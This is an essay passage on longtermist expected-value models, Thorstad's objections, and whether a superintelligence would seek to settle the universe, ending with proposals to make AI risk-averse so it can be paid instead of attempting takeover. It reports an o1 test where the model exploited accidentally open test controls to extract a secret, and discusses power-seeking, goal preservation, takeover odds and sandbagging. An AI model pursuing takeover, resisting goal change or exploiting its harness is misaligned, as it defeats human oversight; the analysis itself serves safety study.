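- **r** is the yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived and taken its place.

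Tarsney models a civilisation that never leaves Earth by dropping the term for stars and ending the integral after 500 million years. The table gives the value of the philanthropist's gift in both cases. The gift beats public health wherever the value is above 1.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Stays on Earth | Expands through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
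| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Reducing existential risk is the better option if r is below 0.000135 a year (about 1.3 percent a century) with expansion, or below 0.000000012 a year (roughly one chance in 800,000 per century) without it. Expansion raises the threshold so much because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long can also settle a thousand times the volume. Over much of the range, a tenfold drop in r therefore multiplies the value by about 10,000.

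Many longtermists accept an estimate of 20 percent for the risk this century, which would make r about 0.0022 a year. If risk stayed that high, public health would be the better option in both cases.

Tarsney chose most of these values to make the case for reducing existential risk difficult. A more optimistic estimate is that $1 million would improve the odds by one in ten billion. If that were right and life in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the gift would be the better choice even without interstellar settlement, so long as r stayed below 0.6 percent a year, which is a risk of about 45 percent a century.

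Uncertainty about r also favours the gift. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The average of the two values in the table is about 1.7, so the gift is the better choice, even though it would not be if r were known to be 1 in 1,000. Tarsney shows that much smaller probabilities are enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of expansion, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then no more than one in a million, makes the gift worth at least 47 units. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance that settlers would surround stars with computers full of happy minds raises the figure to at least 1,100, even without the optimistic value of r.

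Many people are uneasy about letting small probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do, and critics call it fanaticism. Tarsney warns that the advantage over public health might depend on a combination of events with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. How serious the problem is depends on the estimates. If $1 million could improve the odds by one in ten million, and expansion and low later risk were each more likely than not, the relevant probability might be closer to 10⁻⁸. One anonymous reviewer thought the most optimistic settlement scenarios might have probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, an estimate Tarsney considers overconfident.

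The same problem arises with moral uncertainty. If we weigh moral theories by their probability and compare their stakes directly, the total view may outweigh all the others even if we have only slight confidence in it, because it places so much value in the far future. Person-affecting views may then have little influence on our choices even when we think they are probably right. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way.

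### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk often makes reducing risk less valuable, because a civilisation that escapes one danger is likely to fall to the next.

Suppose that every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of all future centuries is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 percent a century, that is only 4v, the value of four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, adds fv, whatever r is. When r is higher, the same fractional cut lowers the chance of extinction by more, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating all risk this century would add only v, the value of one century.

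Thorstad also allows for later centuries being more valuable than the present one. The table shows the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, say from 20 to 18 percent, in units of the present century's value. The last row extends Thorstad's method to cubic growth, which is roughly what steady expansion in all directions would produce.

| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
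|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| N³ | 60 | 73,500 | 75 million |

Expansion through space makes survival more valuable, but the value becomes astronomical only if the risk per century is low. The faster value grows, the more a high risk reduces it, because more of the value lies in centuries that humanity probably won't reach.

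Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. In 2013, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the danger over the whole billion years as a single risk. Humanity would have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries only if the risk per century were no more than about two in a million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many longtermists estimate for this century.

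Bostrom's figure can be right if the reduction applies only to this century and humanity is nearly certain to survive the rest of the billion years. The disagreement is then about whether later centuries will be that safe.

Thorstad makes a related point about biosecurity, the prevention of engineered or accidental epidemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion programme could save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5, in the most favourable of their three models. The estimate ignored every other way humanity might die out. When Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200 per year of life. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so the programme loses most of its advantage. If the total risk were only 1 percent a century, the programme would still be very cheap.

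### Whether the danger will pass

Risk could be high now and the future still enormous if we live in a "time of perils". On this hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk will stay high for a while and then fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent a century until the danger passes and 0.01 percent after that, with every century equally valuable. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about 160 times the present century's value. If it lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 27 times that value. If it lasts 50, civilisation is so unlikely to reach the safe period that the cut is worth only about a tenth of the present century's value, as in the constant-risk model.

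Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, and Tarsney gives some reasons to doubt it. Most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new technologies may create dangers as fast as people deal with old ones. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are probably minor threats compared with hostile AI or engineered diseases, which could spread between planets.

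In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that only some settlements would have to survive. Long distances would make wars slow to fight and leave settlements with little to fight about. Dangerous software or ideas could travel at light speed, but they would need someone to receive them. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and would try to cut off all contact. Even if most settlements died out, a few isolated ones could preserve an enormous future.

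On the forum where Rendall posted this argument, titotal objected that a hostile AI could send a weapon instead of a message, and that a killer probe is easier to send than a human colony. A settlement near Pluto would be about ten years away even for today's spacecraft, and much more fragile than Earth. Kai Williams added that people on other planets would need advanced technology to stay alive, which would make it hard for them to reject technology or do without supplies from Earth. JordanStone argued that more colonies would mean more places where someone might invent a weapon that could destroy them all.

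These objections are strongest for settlements within the solar system. An attack would take much longer to cross interstellar distances, and Rendall expects defenders to have the advantage there. The expansion of space would eventually isolate distant settlements more completely than settlers could, but that will take billions of years, and a civilisation must first survive on a few neighbouring worlds. Space settlement therefore offers less protection in the dangerous early period, when the need is most urgent, than it does later.

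We also don't need to be confident that risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. These risks give expected survival times of 1,000 and 10,000 years. If each is equally likely to be right, we should expect to survive 5,500 years, which is much closer to Ng's 10,000 than we would get by averaging the two risks. Thorstad's objection still matters, because it shows that nearly all the value of preventing a catastrophe today comes from scenarios in which later centuries are safe.

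### Whether survival is all that matters

Bostrom recommends a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote at Forethought, argues that this rule leaves out other ways to improve the long-term future.

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. Use b for doing nothing in particular and x for some action. The action's total effect is

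(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and it is the only one maxipok includes. The second is the gain from making the future better if civilization survives.

Forethought gives the example of a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would also make society more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent for as long as civilisation lasts. If a free future has a value of 1, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government has an expected value of 0.95. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, because it removes the extinction risk.

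The rule would work if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could lead to anything in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it.

The first argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually become nearly ideal, much as a planet's gravity pulls in whatever comes close enough. Forethought responds with the case of an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might understand what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. In another version of the argument, very rich people will run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires have no obvious limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to own more than anyone else. Other rich people might spend their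 fortunes on a mistaken ideal, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

The second argument is that value has an upper limit that many good futures would approach. A hundred billion happy and free people on an unspoiled Earth sounds close to ideal, and few people would accept a 99.9 percent risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, while still being well above what we have already achieved.

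Forethought also argues that badness has no comparable limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. By its estimate, about 10²² star systems are within reach, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a chance of slightly more than one in 10²² of this happening would then make human survival bad in expectation, but Maxipok doesn't recommend extinction.

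The third argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other likely use that only futures devoted to it matter. If pleasure were all that mattered, for example, the best use might be the kind of computer that produced the most pleasure per unit of energy. Forethought interprets the claim as requiring the best uses to be at least a thousand times better than the average of other likely good uses. It warns against defending the claim on the grounds that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since almost every arrangement also fails to be a car and car factories still produce cars.

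The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Forethought also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Most people would probably hesitate to choose the three days, which suggests they don't consider the best possible experience a thousand times better than the best they have known. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, so other minds might be capable of much more happiness, and Forethought remains undecided.

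Even if this third argument's premise were true, it would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups could own different parts of space. If one group used a third of the galaxies in the best way and others wasted the rest, the future would have about a third of its possible value. A small change in each group's share of territory would change the total slightly but permanently. Uncertainty about all three arguments also makes intermediate outcomes more plausible.

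One possible defence of a narrow focus on survival is that the effects of every other change will eventually disappear. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would support preventing the extinction of civilisation rather than existential catastrophe in general. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would have preserved a civilisation of human origin, so efforts to prevent such a takeover would lose their priority.

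Forethought also thinks the chance that some values or institutions will become permanent this century is at least as high as the chance of extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself and checking them for changes. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever settles them first could keep them forever.

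Delay can be useful even when it doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. Forethought suggests, as one option, a temporary ban on claiming or settling space, which would give people time to consider how to divide it. At Ord's rate, a hundred-year ban would put about one fifty-millionth of the galaxies out of reach. On the total view, the ban would be worthwhile if it improved the value of the future by more than that fraction and added no new danger.

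## Judging whether a superintelligence would want the universe

Bostrom expects a superintelligence with no serious rivals to send self-copying probes as far as they can go, whichever of an extremely wide range of goals it has. Some arguments for this prediction cover almost every goal that a mind could have, while others cover only the goals that training is likely to produce, or only the agents that win a competition. We may learn little about the minds that developers will build from a result about all possible minds.

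### Goals that any mind could have

The most general argument is that resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro also argues that a system will try to be the first to explore any region, because acquiring resources early lets it use them for longer and stop others from taking them.

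People pass up many useful things because getting them takes too much effort or material. Bostrom argues that distant resources would take very little of either, because one successful launch of a self-copying probe would be enough. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if each new star added very little. He allows that an agent might still decline to develop a technology because it discounts the future heavily, has made a binding commitment, could be destabilized by the technology, or has a final goal that requires it to abstain.

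Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the argument as a theorem. They divide the universe into regions and assume that an agent values the whole as the sum of its parts. The theorem concerns a region that the agent doesn't care about and can extract resources from without any lasting loss. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal plan includes taking some from that region. This still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

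A toy universe illustrates the theorem. Each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants ones. Burning a digit ruins it but yields a unit of energy, which the agent can spend to turn a zero into a one. If a region doesn't count towards its goal, the agent burns all the digits there, or all but one, provided there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere. If the region does count, the agent sets as many digits as it can to one and burns the rest, so it leaves no region unchanged.

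This result covers every agent that meets the theorem's conditions, whatever the agent values. But the agent must maximise perfectly and have a use for the extra resources. An agent that has completely finished its task has no use for them, so the result doesn't cover it.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the general argument by drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to collect resources first. Gallow does find that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping their present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. Going into space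 might bring more choices, but so might many other plans, and Gallow finds no general bias towards resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Most real options are harder to compare, because each closes off something the other leaves open. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome mainly wants power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants power to bring about a few excellent ones. Tarsney proves that no single ranking of options by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

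The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because that would let it bring about nearly any outcome, including its favourite. A lone superintelligence with probes that take few resources to build would be close to this position. If it had many rivals of similar strength, seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things it might want, so Tarsney thinks the argument would be relatively uninformative.

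Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they allow for different desires. Gallow's agent may care about its own acts, so it might refuse to interrupt calculating pi even to get a better computer. Tarsney's main results concern agents that care only about final outcomes. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. These two possibilities would then roughly cancel out, and the usefulness of power would still make the agent more likely to seek it.

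Counting possible goals can also mislead. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards make it avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no further options. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If the number of states in Dreamland shouldn't matter because a sensible agent might treat them all as much the same, then the number of states shouldn't have counted against shutdown either. Similarly, the universe can be in far more states than Earth can, but that matters only to an agent whose goal distinguishes between them.

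The orthogonality thesis doesn't favour either side. It permits an agent that wants endless paperclips, but it also permits agents with reasons not to expand into space, such as one that values untouched nature, one that wants to keep its activities within the solar system, or one that wants to use as few resources as possible.

### One cosmic goal among many

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024) that a superintelligence might fill the universe without caring very much about doing so. If training gives an agent a jumble of a hundred wants, he thinks at least one will probably cover so much of the world that the agent can always satisfy it slightly better by using more energy. That would be enough to make the agent want to enclose the Sun.

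To see how a minor goal can have such a large effect, suppose that the keeper of a single city also has a slight wish for more monuments, wherever they are. Let x be the number of stars whose energy serves the city and y the number that serve monuments:

U = 0.99 × x/(x + 1) + 0.01 × y.

The city gets 99 percent of the weight, but its part of the formula is bounded, while the monuments' part is linear and gets 1 percent. The keeper should give each star to whichever use adds more, which is an example of what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. The first star adds 0.495 if it goes to the city, whereas any star used for monuments adds 0.01. The city's gain falls to 0.011 for the ninth star and 0.009 for the tenth, so the keeper gives the city nine stars and uses the rest for monuments. With 10²⁰ stars in reach, nearly all of them go to monuments, even though monuments get only 1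 percent of the weight.

Now suppose that the keeper also dislikes expansion, and subtract a penalty for each star it takes beyond the Sun.

| Penalty | Stars for the city | Stars for monuments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | About 10²⁰ |
| 0.009 per star | 9 | About 10²⁰ |
| 0.012 per star | 8 | 0 |
| 0.2 per star | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000, paid once | 9 | About 10²⁰ |

Raising the penalty from 0.009 to 0.012 per star reduces the keeper's territory from about 10²⁰ stars to eight. The change happens at 0.01, where the keeper's dislike of taking a star balances its wish for monuments. Unless the penalty is much larger, the keeper still takes a few stars for the city, because a second star would add 0.165 to the city's part.

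The penalty has to grow as the keeper expands. A one-off penalty for leaving home would make no difference, even at a thousand times the most the city could ever be worth, because the monuments would eventually add 10¹⁸. If the keeper cared instead about the fraction of reachable stars with monuments, the monuments could never add more than 0.01, and a one-off penalty of 0.51 would be enough to keep it at home.

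If a hundred wants are likely to include one that always favours more energy, as Yudkowsky argues, they might also include one that always counts against taking it. We can't infer from the number of wants which would be stronger. If we knew nothing about either, Tarsney's reasoning would suggest a lean towards expansion, because resources are useful for other goals whether the superintelligence likes or dislikes having them.

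Another objection is that a superintelligence would not have one overriding goal. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), evolved agents such as humans have many values and no single utility function, and a truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility to cope with an unpredictable world. But the city's keeper also has more than one value, and it still takes nearly every star. Having many values restrains an agent only if some of them limit how it pursues the others, as Thorstad's respect for the law rules out robbing a bank. If the agent just adds its values together, it will devote most of its resources to the value that can always use more.

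### Goals that training might produce

Developers don't pick goals at random, so we also need to know what training tends to produce. Yudkowsky argues in the same essay that a goal covering an agent's whole model of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. "More monuments" is a shorter instruction than "more monuments within ten kilometres of the town hall before 2100". If training tends to find simple solutions, it may leave the limits out.

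The tendency towards simple goals would favour cosmic ones only if limits on a goal's scope had to be added to it. An agent that learns from separate, self-contained tasks might come to want only to finish its current task, which is a goal both simple and local. A programming agent that cared only about the quality of its code could perform as well as one with goals for the whole galaxy. Both would earn the same rewards in training, because nothing they did there would affect distant stars. Researchers therefore can't tell from the rewards which goal an agent has learned, and the simplicity argument depends on an unproven assumption about which goal training would produce.

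Yudkowsky also argues that developers teach AI systems persistence when they train them on hard problems. Stockfish, a chess program, has no passion for chess, but its search for a winning position leads it to fight for every pawn. A version that let opponents have a pawn when it was sure to win would be more complicated to build.

MIRI's essay also describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a secret string of text, but the server had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open the controls of the machine that ran the test. It used those controls to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the secret.

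The model was remarkably persistent, but its goal was very small. It was trying to get at most one string of text, and nothing suggests that it would have gone on to collect others. Persistence could make a superintelligence more dangerous if it had a cosmic goal, but it wouldn't turn a small goal into a cosmic one.

In other experiments, agents pursued more of something than was useful or than their developers intended. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, then cut down the forest in new surroundings. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and expects that training on a wide range of situations will make such mistakes rarer.

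As evidence of better judgement, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from 2024, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It suggested sensible research strategies, and it refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the work. A good answer shows that a model understands what people want, but it may not show what the model would do with real power. A program could represent common sense accurately and still choose its actions by some other rule. Similarly, people can understand that natural selection shaped their sex drive to produce children and still use contraception.

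We can conclude almost nothing from this evidence about whether a superintelligence would want a galaxy. The tests involve brief tasks, games and questions, and none measures whether a system would give up something now for an outcome centuries away or in another solar system. Even a clear result from such a test would apply only to the model tested, and developers might train its successors quite differently.

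An agent's apparent ambitions also depend on its options. Yudkowsky notes that we can't infer much from a friend who seems to have no ambition to rule the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them. Similarly, an AI system that shows no interest in the stars might have a local goal, or it might lack the means to reach them.

Developers also have reasons to prefer limited goals. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts doesn't want the agent to risk the money on a grand plan, and the agent doesn't need one to do the job well. These reasons may weaken as systems become more capable and people give them broader jobs, such as running a company or curing ageing. Developers might still limit the goals on purpose, so what they build may differ from the default.

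### Agents that settle for good enough

An agent with modest aims might seem unlikely to want the universe. In 1956, Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan whose expected value passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. An agent that needed nine paperclips would have no reason of its own to want a tenth.

Such an agent might, however, build something less modest than itself. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, observes that a satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but may also approve of building a maximiser, since it can expect a maximiser to produce a good enough result. Similarly, a very lazy person with a tireless genie might find that giving it orders took the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry about the safety of satisficing agents.

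This argument shows only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. If several plans pass the threshold, the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among them, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open. It might take the first plan it finds or the one that needs the least effort. The argument applies to any possible satisficer, but it doesn't show how likely a particular one is to launch an expansion.

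It also matters whether the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Suppose a gamble has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise produces none. The expected number is ten, so an agent that accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine would be willing to take it. An agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth would consider the gamble almost worthless and would rather make nine paperclips directly. It would also reject a successor that might take such gambles, because that successor would do a poor job by the original agent's standards.

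The second agent might still build a powerful machine if that made its nine paperclips slightly more certain. Once it had them, it wouldn't care what the machine did next, because a cap on value removes the desire for more without giving the agent a reason to stop the machine.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that avoids the problem in a different way, by rejecting results that are too good as well as too bad. Suppose that it must choose between two of three prizes, worth 0, 5 and 10, and that each pair is equally likely to come up. It accepts only policies with an expected value between 4 and 6. Choosing at random gives exactly 5, so it is acceptable. A maximiser would have to rank the prizes consistently, and any policy that does so has an expected value below 4 or above 6, so the agent has no reason to turn itself into one. The example is artificial, and few people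 would want such an agent, but it proves that not every agent with modest aims has to approve of becoming a maximiser.

### Whether the goals would last

Even if a superintelligence started with a cosmic goal, it might reconsider. People convert to new religions, abandon political causes and change their minds about what makes life worthwhile. A mind much better at reflection could presumably question its own goals too, and might decide that a goal such as covering galaxies with monuments was pointless.

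Omohundro and Bostrom reply that an agent would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. An agent that wants monuments can predict that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Gallow's results partly support this, since a bias toward keeping one's desires is one of the few that random desires produce.

There are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly care for children yet. Omohundro adds that a system that has lost a war might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid being destroyed.

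The reply works best for an agent with a clear, settled goal. An agent with vague or conflicting aims may have to work out what it wants, as people do, and its conclusions could be hard to predict. But reflection doesn't reliably lead to smaller ambitions. A person who at first cares only about their own town may come to care about strangers on other continents, and an agent that at first looks after one city might likewise decide that the city isn't special.

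### What competition would favour

Arguments from competition don't require most agents to have cosmic goals. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone. OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. Many easygoing systems wouldn't prevent an ambitious one from being built, just as people who retire after earning a million dollars don't prevent others from becoming billionaires.

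Commercial pressure is a good reason to expect increasingly persistent systems, because customers will pay for help with harder problems, but it is a weaker reason to expect cosmic goals. Customers want their own problems solved, and a system that neglected those problems to expand into space would be a bad product. Commercial pressure would favour cosmic goals only if they came with abilities that customers value, or if developers couldn't detect them before a system became too powerful to replace.

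The process could also end early. If the first superintelligence wanted only to protect one city, it might see later systems as a threat and prevent anyone from building them. Yudkowsky thinks an international treaty could stop the process, but doesn't expect ordinary commercial development to produce only easygoing superintelligences.

A similar argument applies to competition between superintelligences once they exist. Suppose there are a thousand of them, 999 are content with one star each, and the last one takes 10²⁰ stars. Most of the superintelligences would then have local goals, but together they would hold only about one part in 10¹⁷ of the stars in use. The future of the universe depends on who ends up with the resources, so even if very few superintelligences want to expand, those few could determine it.

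For this to happen, the 999 would have to let the last one leave. Agents with local goals might have good reason to stop it, since a neighbour with a billion stars could easily overrun them. They might agree to patrol the solar system together, or one of them might expand first in self-defence, even if it had no other use for the stars. If a single superintelligence took control before it had any rivals, there would be no competition, and whether it expanded would depend on what it wanted.

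Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, applies similar reasoning to whole civilisations, arguing that once machines can run and extend an industry away from their home planet, expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that not every civilisation would refuse it. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 percent of light speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what one square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels near Earth's orbit would collect in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one such probe a year for 10,000 years could reach about 10,000 nearby star systems. If each successful probe made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

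Ivliev expects these outposts to be quiet. They would be used for research, insurance against disaster and preserving life and knowledge, and a careful civilisation would limit how often the probes copied themselves in case they got out of control. A civilisation could therefore have outposts around a billion stars and leave nearly all their light unused. Many different agents might visit other stars because travel would take few resources, but an agent would need a further reason to consume those stars.

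Others doubt that even this restrained form of expansion would be universal. Ivliev discusses a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that civilisations will hand their major decisions to AI, and that a rational AI may see no point in expanding if the motives are mostly prestige and romance. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have suggested that civilisations that grow too fast collapse, which would leave those that grow slowly or stay at home. If they are right, competition over long periods might favour restraint.

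Our failure to find alien probes doesn't settle the disagreement. Ivliev takes it to mean that no old civilisation within range ever reached the necessary level of technology. But we would also find none if many had reached it and decided not to expand, and small, quiet probes could be in the solar system without our having noticed them.

If other civilisations have already settled much of the universe, a superintelligence from Earth might want all of it but get very little. Bostrom accepts that an agent that starts late may find nothing left to colonise. That would limit what the agent could achieve but wouldn't shrink its goal, and it might still take every unclaimed star, starting with the nearest.

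## Choosing the scope of the goals to build in

Developers may be able to influence a superintelligence's goals, even if they can't control them precisely. They could limit its goals to a place, a period or a task, or make each further unit of resources worth less to it than the last. They could also have it serve everyone's interests or defer to norms that other civilisations might share.

### Limits of place, period and task

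A goal confined to one city gives an agent no reason to fill other galaxies with whatever it values, so a mistake in the goal would do less damage. But the agent might still collect stars to keep the city safe. Suppose the city has a 0.01/R chance of disaster when the agent has R stars. The second star cuts the chance from 1 percent to half a percent. The thousandth cuts it by only about one in 100 million, but an agent with no reason to stop would still take that star and every later one.

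A small penalty for using resources changes this. If the keeper loses c for each star it uses, measured on the same scale as the city's survival, it stops at R stars, where 0.01/R² = c. A penalty of one in a million stops it at about 100 stars, and one in a trillion at about 100,000. Keeping it to one star takes a penalty of more than one in 200. Such small penalties work because each extra star adds less safety than the last, whereas each extra monument in the earlier example was worth as much as the one before. The penalty must also cover everything the keeper causes others to use, which is hard to ensure, because otherwise the keeper could build a second agent to collect the stars.

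A deadline is a simpler way to limit expansion, but an agent with one has no reason to care what happens afterwards. If its concern for the city ended on 31 December, it might empty the reservoirs that evening. Limiting an agent to one task at a time has the same drawback, although people can inspect the results before assigning the next one.

Both limits also conflict with what customers want. Forethought expects people to ask AI systems to make scientific discoveries and run businesses, which seems to require an interest in more than the immediate future. It also doubts that developers could easily remove the desire for resources, because AI systems need resources to complete many of their training tasks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes shaping that desire instead.

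### The price of cooperation

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems so that resources have diminishing value for them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. This is mainly meant as a safety net. If an AI turned out to want paperclips, people could pay it to cooperate, and it would have something to lose by rebelling.

The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value of money falls. In the main example, α is 0.01. A sure $40 then has a utility of 0.330, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. It would still choose the gamble over a sure $5, because the two options are equally good at about $38.

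An agent whose utility is linear in resources would be far harder to win over with an offer. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. The attempt is worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer more than half for it to cooperate. That would give up most of the universe to paperclips, and an AI with so much might soon be able to seize the rest. If it also thought there was only a 51 percent chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98 percent of the universe.

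The bounded function U = R/(R + k) gives a much lower price. Winning the universe is worth almost 1, so an even chance of winning it is worth almost 0.5. A sure grant of k is also worth k/(k + k) = 0.5, so it matches the gamble. More generally, if p is the chance that a takeover succeeds and q is the chance that people pay as promised, the grant g that makes the agent indifferent is

g = kp/(q − p).

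The earlier example set k at one star. No company can give that much, so the value of resources has to start falling at amounts people can give.

In the table, k is $100 and α is 0.01, so the first dollar is about equally valuable under both functions. Each entry is the offer that is exactly as valuable as the takeover attempt, so people would have to pay slightly more.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Linear | R/(R + k) | 1 − e^(−αw) |
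|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% of the universe | $100 | $69 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $5,000 | $393 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% of the universe | $900 | $230 |
| 99% | 100% | 99% of the universe | $9,900 | $461 |
| 90% | 80% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Forethought uses the second row as its main example and rounds the price up to $394. That is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's preferences and partly because the AI might have interests that deserve moral consideration.

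α doesn't have to be exact. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for superintelligent labour. But if α were too large, the agent would prefer small, safe thefts to honest pay. For example, an agent with α above about 0.07 would choose a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 for cooperating.

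Forethought prefers the exponential function partly because an agent with it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Under R/(R + k), an agent with savings of s treats further gains as if k were k + s. If it had a million dollars that it could keep after a failed takeover, it would want another $1,000,100 to give up a 50% chance of gaining the universe. Under the exponential function, it would still want only $69.

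Payment could also stop an AI from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 percent. A linear agent would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return for solving it, while Forethought's example agent would want $1.99. Forethought's agent could still take risks with other people's money, as a cautious trader does when a hedge fund pays bonuses for bold investments.

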